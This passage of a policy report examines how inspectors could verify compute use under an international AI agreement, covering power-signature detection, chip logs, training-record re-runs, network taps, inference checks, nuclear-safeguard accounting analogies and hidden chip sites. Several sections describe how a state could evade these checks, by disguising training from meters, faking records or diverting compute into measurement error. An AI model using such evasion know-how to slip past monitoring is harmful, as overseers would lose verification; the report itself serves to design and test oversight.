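Monitoring a whole building would need far fewer instruments. A large training run alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and communication among chips, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective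 disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way.

In small training experiments, an operator using that disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. If that held for frontier models, hiding from the meter would raise C and lower the example's N from 0.31 to between 0.08 and 0.16. A detector that a state can evade may therefore still tighten the bound. However, the evidence for this detector is synthetic, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

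Methods for finding signatures in network traffic are less developed. In principle, devices on the cables between servers could record what the chips send one another. Baker and colleagues estimate that one such connection carries about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only samples. Researchers have not yet solved the problem of confirming from those samples that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

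Signatures may also become less useful as AI development changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as they converge. A detector that looks for weight updates would already find little during the hours of post-training when chips are generating attempts at problems.

### Combining logs with energy data

Logs and meters have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both. A log is detailed, but the inspected state may have compromised the software that writes it. A sealed meter is outside the state's control, but the same reading can come from many low-energy operations or a few high-energy ones. If the state removes a job from the log, the electricity for that job still appears on the meter. A log that records number formats and clock speeds makes the meter's imprecision harder to exploit. If the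 log is reliable, it could also supply the clock speed that inspectors need for the power estimate.

Checking chip logs against energy data only works if the two come from separate sources. Readings from a GPU's built-in power sensor reach inspectors through the same chip as the log, so agreement between them proves little. Rahman and Tajdari compared separate sources on a small scale when they checked a desktop GPU's reported power against a plug-in meter for 49 workloads.

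Logs and meters both miss chips that inspectors don't know about and chips that draw power through a cable that bypasses the meter. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend looking for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the recorded power with the heat a site gives off. If the manufacturer has understated a chip's peak speed, the totals calculated from logged chip-hours and from energy use will both be too low. Neither source can reveal an exaggerated declaration, so inspectors still have to re-run some of the declared work.

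More readings don't reduce these errors, because the errors all push the total in the same direction. Baker and colleagues think measurement from outside the chip suits agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computation. They expect agreements to tolerate this better in their early years than later, when C will be lower and states will have more computation available.

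## Checking training-run records and other declared uses

The bound's second premise is that the state has described each declared use accurately. Chip logs and power meters can't confirm this, so inspectors need separate evidence that the work took place and used as much computation as the state claimed.

Repeating a large training run to check its record would cost as much as the original and require the owner to hand over its data and weights. Rounding differences would also make the second run drift away from the first. Shavit therefore proposes re-running only small pieces and using traces left on the chips to link those pieces to what the chips did.

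### From a saved fragment to a whole run

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds only a piece of it. In Shavit's design, each chip saves its piece at random moments, about once every ten days, and computes a short string from it called a hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. Inspectors collect only the hash, but they can later demand the piece that matches it.

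They can learn little from the piece alone, since it is a long list of numbers from a model of unknown size. But the model's settings and the order of its training data almost completely determine those numbers. The owner therefore has to supply the record of the training run that produced them, including the data batches in training order and the checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals.

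Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, they load the earlier checkpoint onto a cluster that both states trust, train it on the recorded batches, and measure how far the result is from the later checkpoint. The two must be close, but rounding keeps them from being identical. If a chip saved its piece of the model at the end of the re-run segment, the matching part of the re-run model must also be close to that piece. The cluster has no outside connection or permanent storage, and it outputs only whether the record passed.

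Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of re-running in 2021 as "proof of learning", a way for developers to show that they had trained a model themselves. An arms agreement is a harder case because a cheating state has the original record, unlike someone who falsely claims another developer's model. The state may also be willing to use more computation to produce a false record than the real run took.

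Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a short declared number. The state would also commit to its settings and data before training by having the chips log a hash of them. At that point the state can't know which weights the chips will later save, so it can't choose a false record to fit them.

A rule that requires committing to training data in advance suits pre-training better than reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Those attempts don't exist when the run begins, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the rule to them.

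### How many chips inspectors must check

The snapshots help only if inspectors examine a chip that has one. Shavit calculates how many chips they must sample. For a run that lasts a year, the formula simplifies to

chips to check per year = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where p is the chance of detection that inspectors want and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip both took part in the run and saved a snapshot of it.

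A state with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year using 314 of them, or 0.314 per cent of its stock, at their full theoretical speed. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run is the product of these two percentages, about 0.3 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors must check 771 chips a year, or about 63 a month.

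Assuming that chips run at full speed is cautious, because a real run would need more of them and so be easier to find. Shavit finds that spreading the work over a longer period with fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, because inspectors get more rounds of sampling. Strictly, the guarantee applies to runs of twice the stated size, since a snapshot from the first half of a run shows a model still below the limit. If the agreement requires a record for every run, an early snapshot with no matching record would also count against the state.

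For the million chips in the running example, the same formula gives about 150 checks a year to catch a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Catching a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would take about 76,000 checks. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so about 76 inspectors would be enough even for the lower limit. The sampling is therefore practical if the records are hard to fake.

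### Checking what a run cost

An authentic record shows that a run took place, but the accounts must also include how much compute it used. Analysts commonly estimate this in two ways. A parameter-based estimate assumes six FLOP per weight per token, and a hardware-based estimate uses chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, found that the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two for the same run.

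Suppose the state in the example declares a run that one method estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the other at 10^27. If inspectors accept the higher figure and the lower one is right, they subtract 5 × 10^26 FLOP too much, which is enough for an entire generation. The true R is then about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and N is 1.31, not the 0.31 shown in the accounts. If they accept the lower figure and the higher one is right, an honest state has 5 × 10^26 FLOP it can't explain.

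Always choosing the lower figure would be safe but nearly useless. If it halved the computation credited to all declared work, about half of the total would be unexplained and N would be about 3.3. A remainder of five per cent is therefore realistic only if inspectors can measure the computation used for declared work much more precisely than in these estimates.

Part of the gap may come from repeated calculations, which the parameter-based method leaves out. Re-running a sampled segment of the training run could narrow the rest. If the trusted cluster has the same type of chip, inspectors can time the segment and scale the result up to the whole run. A small cluster won't reproduce all the time that thousands of chips spend waiting for one another, so inspectors would still need to allow for that.

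### Recording everything and checking a sample

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware inside the chip, which a rival state may not trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes collecting the evidence from network cables instead. The system would work with existing chips and should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

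The main instrument is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The tap hashes this traffic in batches without interpreting it. Only the hashes leave the building, through an optical fibre that splits to send both states the same signal. The inspected state recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap is sending nothing else. It also keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and a list of what each stretch represents.

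Months later, inspectors can choose hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The inspected state feeds this data into an isolated set of machines inside its own data centre. Each state trusts one of the machines, and a third party trusts another. All the machines check that the data matches the hashes, re-run the work and compare results. No result leaves the isolated set unless the machines agree.

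Even the fast AI chips that re-run the calculation don't need to be trustworthy. A simple, trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the output that the state declared. A compromised chip therefore can't copy that output and has to do the calculation.

Inspectors need to check only a small sample of records if the state has to commit to all of them before it knows which ones they will examine, because a single failed check could expose the state. If a share x of the records is false and each check always recognises a false one, n random checks find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n. For a given x, this probability doesn't depend on the size of the state's chip stock.

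The table applies Cankaya's figures to the running example, assuming that each check covers an equal slice of the declared computation.

| Random checks, all passed | Largest false share still plausible (95% confidence) | N, allowing for that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.33 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.32 |

About 25 clean checks would rule out the 12 per cent error that alone would bring N to one. Equal slices matter because inspectors who sampled by job could miss a few enormous false entries among millions of small true ones.

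The assumption that every check recognises a false record matters even more. If checks miss half of the false records at random, inspectors can compensate by doing about twice as many checks, but more sampling will not catch a kind of false record that passes every time.

Cankaya also expects that checking only the total FLOP used to train a model, or the split between training and inference, would not stop covert AI development. He wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, meaning each time data runs through a model. This standard is much stricter than compute accounting needs, but a state that met it would have far less room to misdescribe its work.

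### Inference

Inference may be most of what a state declares, and it consists of many small jobs. Cankaya's overview assumes about 17 billion requests a day for 200,000 chips. Inspectors can easily check a sample of these jobs, because each answer is short enough to re-run in full. They can also re-run it faster than the original chips produced it. A model normally writes one token at a time, but inspectors already have the whole answer and can process all its tokens together.

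Checking is difficult because the same question can produce different answers. Models choose tokens partly at random. Computers also round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on factors such as the type of chip and how many requests it handles at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times with random token selection switched off and still produced 80 different outputs.

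The method has both sides use the same seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so that deliberate randomness doesn't make their outputs differ. The inspector's copy of the model then chose the same token as the operator's more than 98 per cent of the time. When the choices differ, the inspector calculates how far its copy scored its own token above the operator's. Rounding tends to cause small gaps, while a different model causes larger or more frequent ones.

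Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers, using at most 300 tokens of output. Detecting this compression helps compute accounting because a compressed model can need less chip time than the declared one. A subtler change, compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

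The results were weaker when the inspector had to allow for several types of chip. On the 30-billion-weight model, the standard test could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness or a fault that affected one token in a hundred. It could detect both of these when the operator and the inspector used the same hardware and software.

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors needn't tolerate any rounding differences. In his experiments, inference gave bit-for-bit identical results when he fixed the chip type, the software, the number format, the batch size (the number of requests processed together) and how the model was divided among chips. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

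Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a system is running, so the operator would have to record one extra number per forward pass. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia GPU. He tested it mostly on separate parts of a 4-billion-weight model, plus one complete forward pass. An inspecting state might therefore not need the same chips as the state it inspects, although the program is not yet optimized for speed.

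Exact results could also help inspectors estimate chip time. Generating text one token at a time is limited mainly by how fast a chip can load the model's weights, so answering many users together takes much less chip time per answer than answering them one by one. If an inspector assumes small batches when a state used large ones, the inspector will overestimate the chip time needed. Cankaya found that changing the batch size usually changed the rounding errors, so inspectors can use those errors to check the declared batch size. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so this check fails for some of the longest inputs.

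Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching a model's internal calculations shows only that the model could have processed a text, not that it wrote it. Their shared-seed test provides stronger evidence because it also checks how the model chose each token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which uses cryptographic proofs to check inference, has a related limit. According to the paper, proving that a standard version of the calculation gives the declared result is not evidence that the original calculation took place.

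For compute accounting, inspectors need to know that particular chips spent particular hours on the declared work. Network taps provide some of this information by linking an answer to a group of servers and to roughly the time it left them. Inspectors could then simulate how busy those servers must have been and compare this with the number of tokens they produced. Cankaya describes work on this kind of resource accounting as still under way.

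### Keeping users' data private

Users' questions may contain medical details, trade secrets or government business, and neither state will want the other to read them. In Cankaya's design, the text stays in the data centre and inspectors normally learn only that the sampled records passed. The operator must still keep the conversations, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as inspectors may ask for them, which could conflict with promises to delete users' data.

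The same checks can limit how much information an operator can smuggle out in a model's answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) reduced the information someone could hide in a 30-billion-parameter model's output to under 0.5 per cent.

Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for an isolated room, because they let the operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. But they are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take over 18 days, although one pass can cover a finished answer.

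Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all passed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules, even with 200,000 chips in service. For a model 100 times larger, he expects the same assurance to take ten times as many proving chips. However, the proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them efficiently reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding.

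### Uses that inspectors cannot re-run

States also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, which leaves no model weights to trace. In 2023 Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training. He concluded that some chips would have to be exempt from his scheme, perhaps including those for education and small-scale research. His guarantee covers only the chips that inspectors may monitor, so compute accounting has to count all the computation the exempt chips could have done as unexplained. In the example, exempting five per cent of the chips would roughly double R and raise N to about 0.62.

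If a state declares chips idle, inspectors could fill their memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times. If the state had used the space for something else, it would have to fetch the data from elsewhere and would answer late. Memory in the same server responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while memory in another server takes one to two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can reliably distinguish the two.

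### What remains unsolved

Training records are the weakest part of the evidence. When Shavit wrote, other researchers had already found ways to defeat the original proof-of-learning test, and no method provably guaranteed that a record was the original. He suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that a state could never be sure a false record would pass. Secrecy could deter cheating, but it does not help inspectors estimate how often they would miss it.

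The inference experiments don't close this gap because Karvonen et al. and Cankaya tested finished models, whose weights stay fixed. In training, each step changes the weights, so a small difference at one step carries over into the next.

Training is also harder to tap than inference. A tap can monitor inference on a group of a few hundred chips through a relatively slow outside connection, but a training run may span an entire cluster, whose internal connections carry far more data. Cankaya thinks inspectors would have to record random samples of that traffic, and engineers are still studying whether they can split such fast optical signals reliably. In reinforcement learning, the attempts a model learns from may never leave the cluster, so a tap on the outside connection would not capture them.

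The taps need testing against determined attackers. They capture only communication that passes through the monitored cables, so inspectors also have to suppress radio signals and signals sent along power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors can realistically reduce hidden communication to below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate it.

Finally, a failed check doesn't show whether the inspected state cheated. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the inspection software may have misjudged an unusual case. The checks won't deter cheating if states can dismiss every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement won't last if they treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on how much more the inspected state must disclose after each unexplained failure, though no procedure for this exists yet.

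## Measurement error, hidden chips and the unexplained remainder

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with accounts that don't balance. A plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid rarely ends a year with exactly the amount expected from its records, and inspectors then have to work out whether anyone took the difference. Inspectors face the same problem when they account for compute, and they can use most of the same methods.

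### Material unaccounted for

In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, defines *material unaccounted for* (MUF) as the difference between the stock in the books and the stock the operator measures:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the measured stock at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If the operator measures 89 kg, the MUF is 1 kg.

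For computation, the measured total corresponds to the book stock in plutonium accounting, and the sum of verified uses to the measured stock. R is the measured total minus the sum of verified uses, plus an allowance for measurement error. The analogy is limited because a used chip-hour no longer exists, unlike missing plutonium.

The IAEA treats countable items differently from loose material. If a facility holds only sealed items, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. If a plant processes loose material, the IAEA expects some MUF, which can be negative. Chips are countable items, but computation behaves like loose material. A chip missing from a rack gives an inspector something to investigate, but a gap of 10^24 FLOP in a total of 3.1 × 10^27 probably doesn't.

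The standard error of the MUF (σMUF) is the typical size of the gap that measurement error alone would produce. Operators calculate it from the uncertainty of each measurement and the quantity of material involved. The IAEA expects about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 per cent at a separate waste store. These values date from the 1970s and reflect how real plants performed.

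*Diversion* means taking safeguarded nuclear material for a forbidden use. The IAEA measures material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be excluded, which for plutonium is 8 kg. A state can take a significant quantity all at once (*abrupt* diversion) or in small amounts that add up to one between two stocktakings (*protracted* diversion).

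In compute accounting, the compute needed to produce a generation, C, corresponds to the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards. In the running example, an abrupt diversion would put all one million chips on secret work for about two weeks, while a protracted one might use a few per cent of their time for months.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes

In 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for 70 kg of plutonium. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that this was enough for nine atomic bombs, and that a non-proliferation group in Washington had asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. On 10 May, Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had built up as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle dangerous material. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quotes a spokesman for the operator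 as saying that nobody had expected so much to stick in the production line.

Takahashi, Seya and Hirata, who were on the operator's own staff, had anticipated the problem in *A Measurement Method of Holdup in Glove Boxes of the PFPF* (1990). They wrote that it was difficult to clean out all the material and that the amount left behind was not negligible for inspections. Cleaning also greatly disrupted production, so they wanted a way to measure the plutonium in place.

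The gap was not due to diversion, but it still hurt Japan politically. A Dr Takagi told The Christian Science Monitor (*Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*) that Japan had probably not diverted any plutonium, but that other countries might suspect it had if the IAEA could not establish where the plutonium was. At the time, Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its own nuclear material.

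A data centre could build up a similar gap through jobs that crashed before anyone saved a record, or tests that engineers never logged. Japan could eventually point to the dust to explain its gap, but a state that has lost the records of a crashed job has no comparable evidence to show.

### How large a diversion inspectors would notice

Suppose inspectors measure the example's total of 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The IAEA expects the same relative accuracy of a plutonium extraction plant. Nobody has shown that compute accounting can do this well, and the power measurements discussed earlier suggest that it can't yet.

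Inspectors have to decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve and inspectors accept a false alarm at 5 per cent of visits to an honest state, they should raise the alarm when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A state that diverts exactly this much has an even chance of escaping notice, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To be 95 per cent sure of an alarm, inspectors need the diversion to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

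detection limit = (1.645 + 1.645) × σMUF ≈ 3.3 × 3.1 × 10^25 ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about a fifth of a generation.

| Computation diverted in one quarter | Share of a generation | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.06 | 26% |
| 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.10 | 50% |
| 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.12 | 64% |
| 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.20 | 95% |

The detection limit takes up about 3.3 percentage points of the example's 5 per cent remainder. The other 1.7 points have to cover everything inspectors can't verify, such as chips exempt from inspection.

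With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per visit, an honest state that receives four visits a year has a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 1 per cent reduces that chance to about 4 per cent, but it also raises the detection limit to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the compute needed for a generation, so a cheating state could hide more compute. More accurate measurement would allow both fewer false alarms and a lower detection limit. If the standard error were 5 per cent, the limit would exceed the compute needed for a whole generation, which affects how often inspectors should visit.

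The right false-alarm rate can't be determined by statistics. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban in 1963, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. The two sides to an AI agreement would similarly have to negotiate a false-alarm rate they could both accept, preferably before the first false alarm occurred.

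### Errors that don't average out

The detection limit assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low. Suppose each chip's power reading is off by a random 5 per cent. Across a million chips, the high and low readings almost cancel, and the total is typically off by only 0.005 per cent. But if a shared calibration fault makes every reading 5 per cent too low, the total is also 5 per cent too low, however many chips the inspectors measure.

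The second kind of error, called systematic, persists from one visit to the next. A wrong assumption about cooling or utilisation is one example. A random error of 1 per cent per quarter only doubles in absolute size over four quarters, because some quarters offset others. The smallest diversion inspectors could detect across the year would then be 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.41 of a generation. If the whole 1 per cent is systematic, both the error and the detection limit quadruple over the year, and the limit reaches 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.82 of a generation.

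One-sided errors added up at Tokai's plutonium extraction plant, which is separate from the fuel plant. The plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than estimated, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Officials later traced most of the gap. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that 106 kg had ended up in liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed and 12 kg had probably stuck in fuel tubes that went out with other waste. All of these losses made the plant's output smaller than expected, so another year of operation could only widen the gap. The remaining 59 kg was unexplained, which is less than 1 per cent of the plutonium the plant should have extracted but more than seven significant quantities.

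Systematic errors also give the inspected state an advantage, because it may know about them when the inspectors don't. If its engineers know that a meter reads 2 per cent low, they can divert 2 per cent of the computation without making an alarm more likely. The IAEA lists this technique, "diversion into MUF", among the ways a state might conceal what it has taken. Repeating the inspection doesn't help, because the meter will still read 2 per cent low.

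Random errors should produce some negative gaps as well as positive ones, so a long run of positive gaps suggests either a systematic error or a protracted diversion. Inspectors can't tell which from the accounts alone. At Tokai, a slow theft would have produced much the same records as the plutonium dust did.

### Why a clean inspection doesn't reset the count

The state can continue a secret run from one interval into the next by saving the unfinished model. The model's 400 billion weights and the extra numbers needed to resume training take up several terabytes and fit on a few drives, which the state can hide before an inspection.

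If a state used the example's whole unexplained remainder, 0.31 of a generation, on an undeclared run every quarter, the run would finish about three weeks into the fourth quarter. Inspectors might find the partial model before then if a sampled chip had saved a fragment that matched no declared run. But seizing that copy would not undo the progress if the state had another.

The accounts therefore need a running total. The IAEA keeps one for plutonium, called cumulative MUF, by adding up the MUF from successive periods. It also has separate goals for abrupt diversion, which interim checks are meant to catch in time, and protracted diversion, which closing the full balance is meant to reveal. An AI agreement could likewise test each quarter's gap for a fast run and the running total for a slow one.

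How much a running total helps depends on what is in the remainder. If all the measurement error is random, the allowance for it grows more slowly than the number of quarters. But computation that inspectors can't verify adds up in full. In the example, where they can't verify 1.7 per cent of the total, the limit on secret work would reach one generation shortly after the fifth quarter. If random errors didn't cancel out, it would reach that level early in the fourth quarter.

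The running total should fall when someone explains part of an earlier gap, as officials did at Tokai. To allow this in compute accounting, both states would have to keep old logs and training records, possibly for years. If they deleted the records after a successful visit, that quarter's unexplained remainder would stay in the total permanently.

### Looking for hidden sites

None of these accounts covers chips that inspectors don't know about. To find those chips, inspectors have to find the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this gets harder as the buildings get smaller.

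A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat requires an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, but the chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside such a small building stands out in a satellite image.

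A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with an ordinary-looking air conditioner. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures show the same equipment, and a state can refuse to let them fly over.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. This figure depends on one study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, since they have methods that don't appear in published research.

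Electricity records are less distinctive. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have loads like that too. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the records from the inspected state's own utilities.

A state breaking an agreement will try to hide its chips. It could put them in a large building where a cooling tower is normal, or next to a factory that already uses a lot of power. Because chips can be concealed in such ways, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They describe this concealment as under-investigated, so the range is an untested judgement.

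On the example's assumptions, 10,000 hidden chips working alone would need about four years to produce a generation (0.06 a quarter), and 100,000 would need less than five months (0.6 a quarter). This range applies to a single site. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would have the same total capacity as the largest single site, and each would be near the limit of what satellites can reveal. But the state would have to train one model across all ten, which is harder than training in one place.

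Hiding more sites means involving more people. Baker and colleagues expect the success of whistleblower programmes to depend on how many accomplices a secret project has and how loyal they are. A 100,000-chip site needs builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might talk, while a container with 100 chips may need only a few people.

### Chips with no known owner

Inspectors can also estimate the number of hidden chips by counting all the chips ever made and subtracting those they can locate. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Apart from China's share, that left 3.36 million with other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the chips without a named owner, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one state had a million hidden H100-equivalents, they would add about six generations a quarter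 in the example.

The 3.36 million chips are what is left after Epoch AI estimates how many the large buyers own, mainly from company reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI assigns these chips to "Other". Many of their owners are well known. Epoch AI names smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects and research laboratories, but has no complete breakdown. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover where the chips are, and they can't be located from the owner's name alone because a company based in one country may run its chips in another.

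In April 2026, Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". This bookkeeping mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5 per cent. The error was as large as the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten believe are unaccounted for.

The count is also out of date, because the ownership data stops at the end of 2025. At that point, the five largest cloud and internet companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. In November, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom had shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, counting only the chips it makes with Google. If the share of chips without a known owner has stayed the same, the number of those chips has grown with the total.

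Smuggling provides better evidence that chips go unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Allegations in indictments and press reports add up to nearly 300,000. To estimate the total from these, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and it used a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a separate estimate from the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China and the volumes they handle. The two approaches gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, although both depend heavily on press reports.

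One case in the data shows how accounting for individual chips would work. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Epoch AI estimates the missing 50,000 at around 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most appear to be newer and faster models. By coincidence, that is almost exactly the number of hidden chips that would bring N to one in the example. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

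Customs records offer another check. The IAEA compares the quantity recorded as shipped from one site with the quantity recorded as received at the next, and calls any gap a shipper/receiver difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds a large gap of this kind in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling.

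Without simultaneous inspections or reliable serial numbers, an inspected state could also send some of its declared chips to a hidden site and show inspectors the same replacements at several data centres. The IAEA worries about a similar problem with plutonium, which a state might borrow from one plant to cover a shortage at another during an inspection. One remedy is to inspect both plants at the same time.

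Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and many may be running in ordinary data centres that China could declare if it joined an agreement. If it declared none of the 660,000 smuggled chips, they would add about four generations per quarter under the example's assumptions. Inspectors would have to locate more than 80 per cent of them to keep N below one.

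## What counts as a model generation

The bound's fourth premise is that a new generation costs at least C. Inspectors can't test this until the two states agree on what a generation is, and there are at least three reasonable definitions:

- A *from-scratch model* starts with random weights, and the developer takes it through the whole of pre-training.
- A *capability step* is a model that beats the state's previous best by an agreed margin on agreed tests, however the developer made it.
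- An *assisted successor* is a model for which the previous model did an agreed share of the research, such as half of the programming and experiments.

For a from-scratch model, C is the computation in an entire training run. For a capability step, C is the least additional computation that takes any model the state already has past the margin, which could be far less than a full run. For an assisted successor, C also includes the computation used to run the previous model for that assistance, unless the state can disguise this as ordinary use.

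The European Union's AI Act comes closest to counting only models trained from scratch. When the original developer trains a model further, the result is "never a new model", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Anyone else who modifies a model becomes responsible for a new one only if they use more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These rules spare companies paperwork for every small update. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which modifications using far less than a third of the original computation materially changed what a model could do.

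A count of from-scratch models can miss new releases built on an older pre-trained model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. If this is right, the count would leave out all of those releases but include GPT-4.5, which OpenAI "quietly retired", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

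### Training that starts from an existing model

The definitions disagree most when a developer doesn't start from nothing.

| Case | From-scratch model? | Capability step? | Assisted successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy post-training of a declared base model | No | If it passes the margin | If the previous model did enough of the research |
| Smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | Yes, if its weights started at random | Only if it beats the state's previous best | Only if supplying training data counts as research |
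| Continuous training with no start or end | Once at most | Each time it passes the margin | Whenever the model did enough of the research behind an update |
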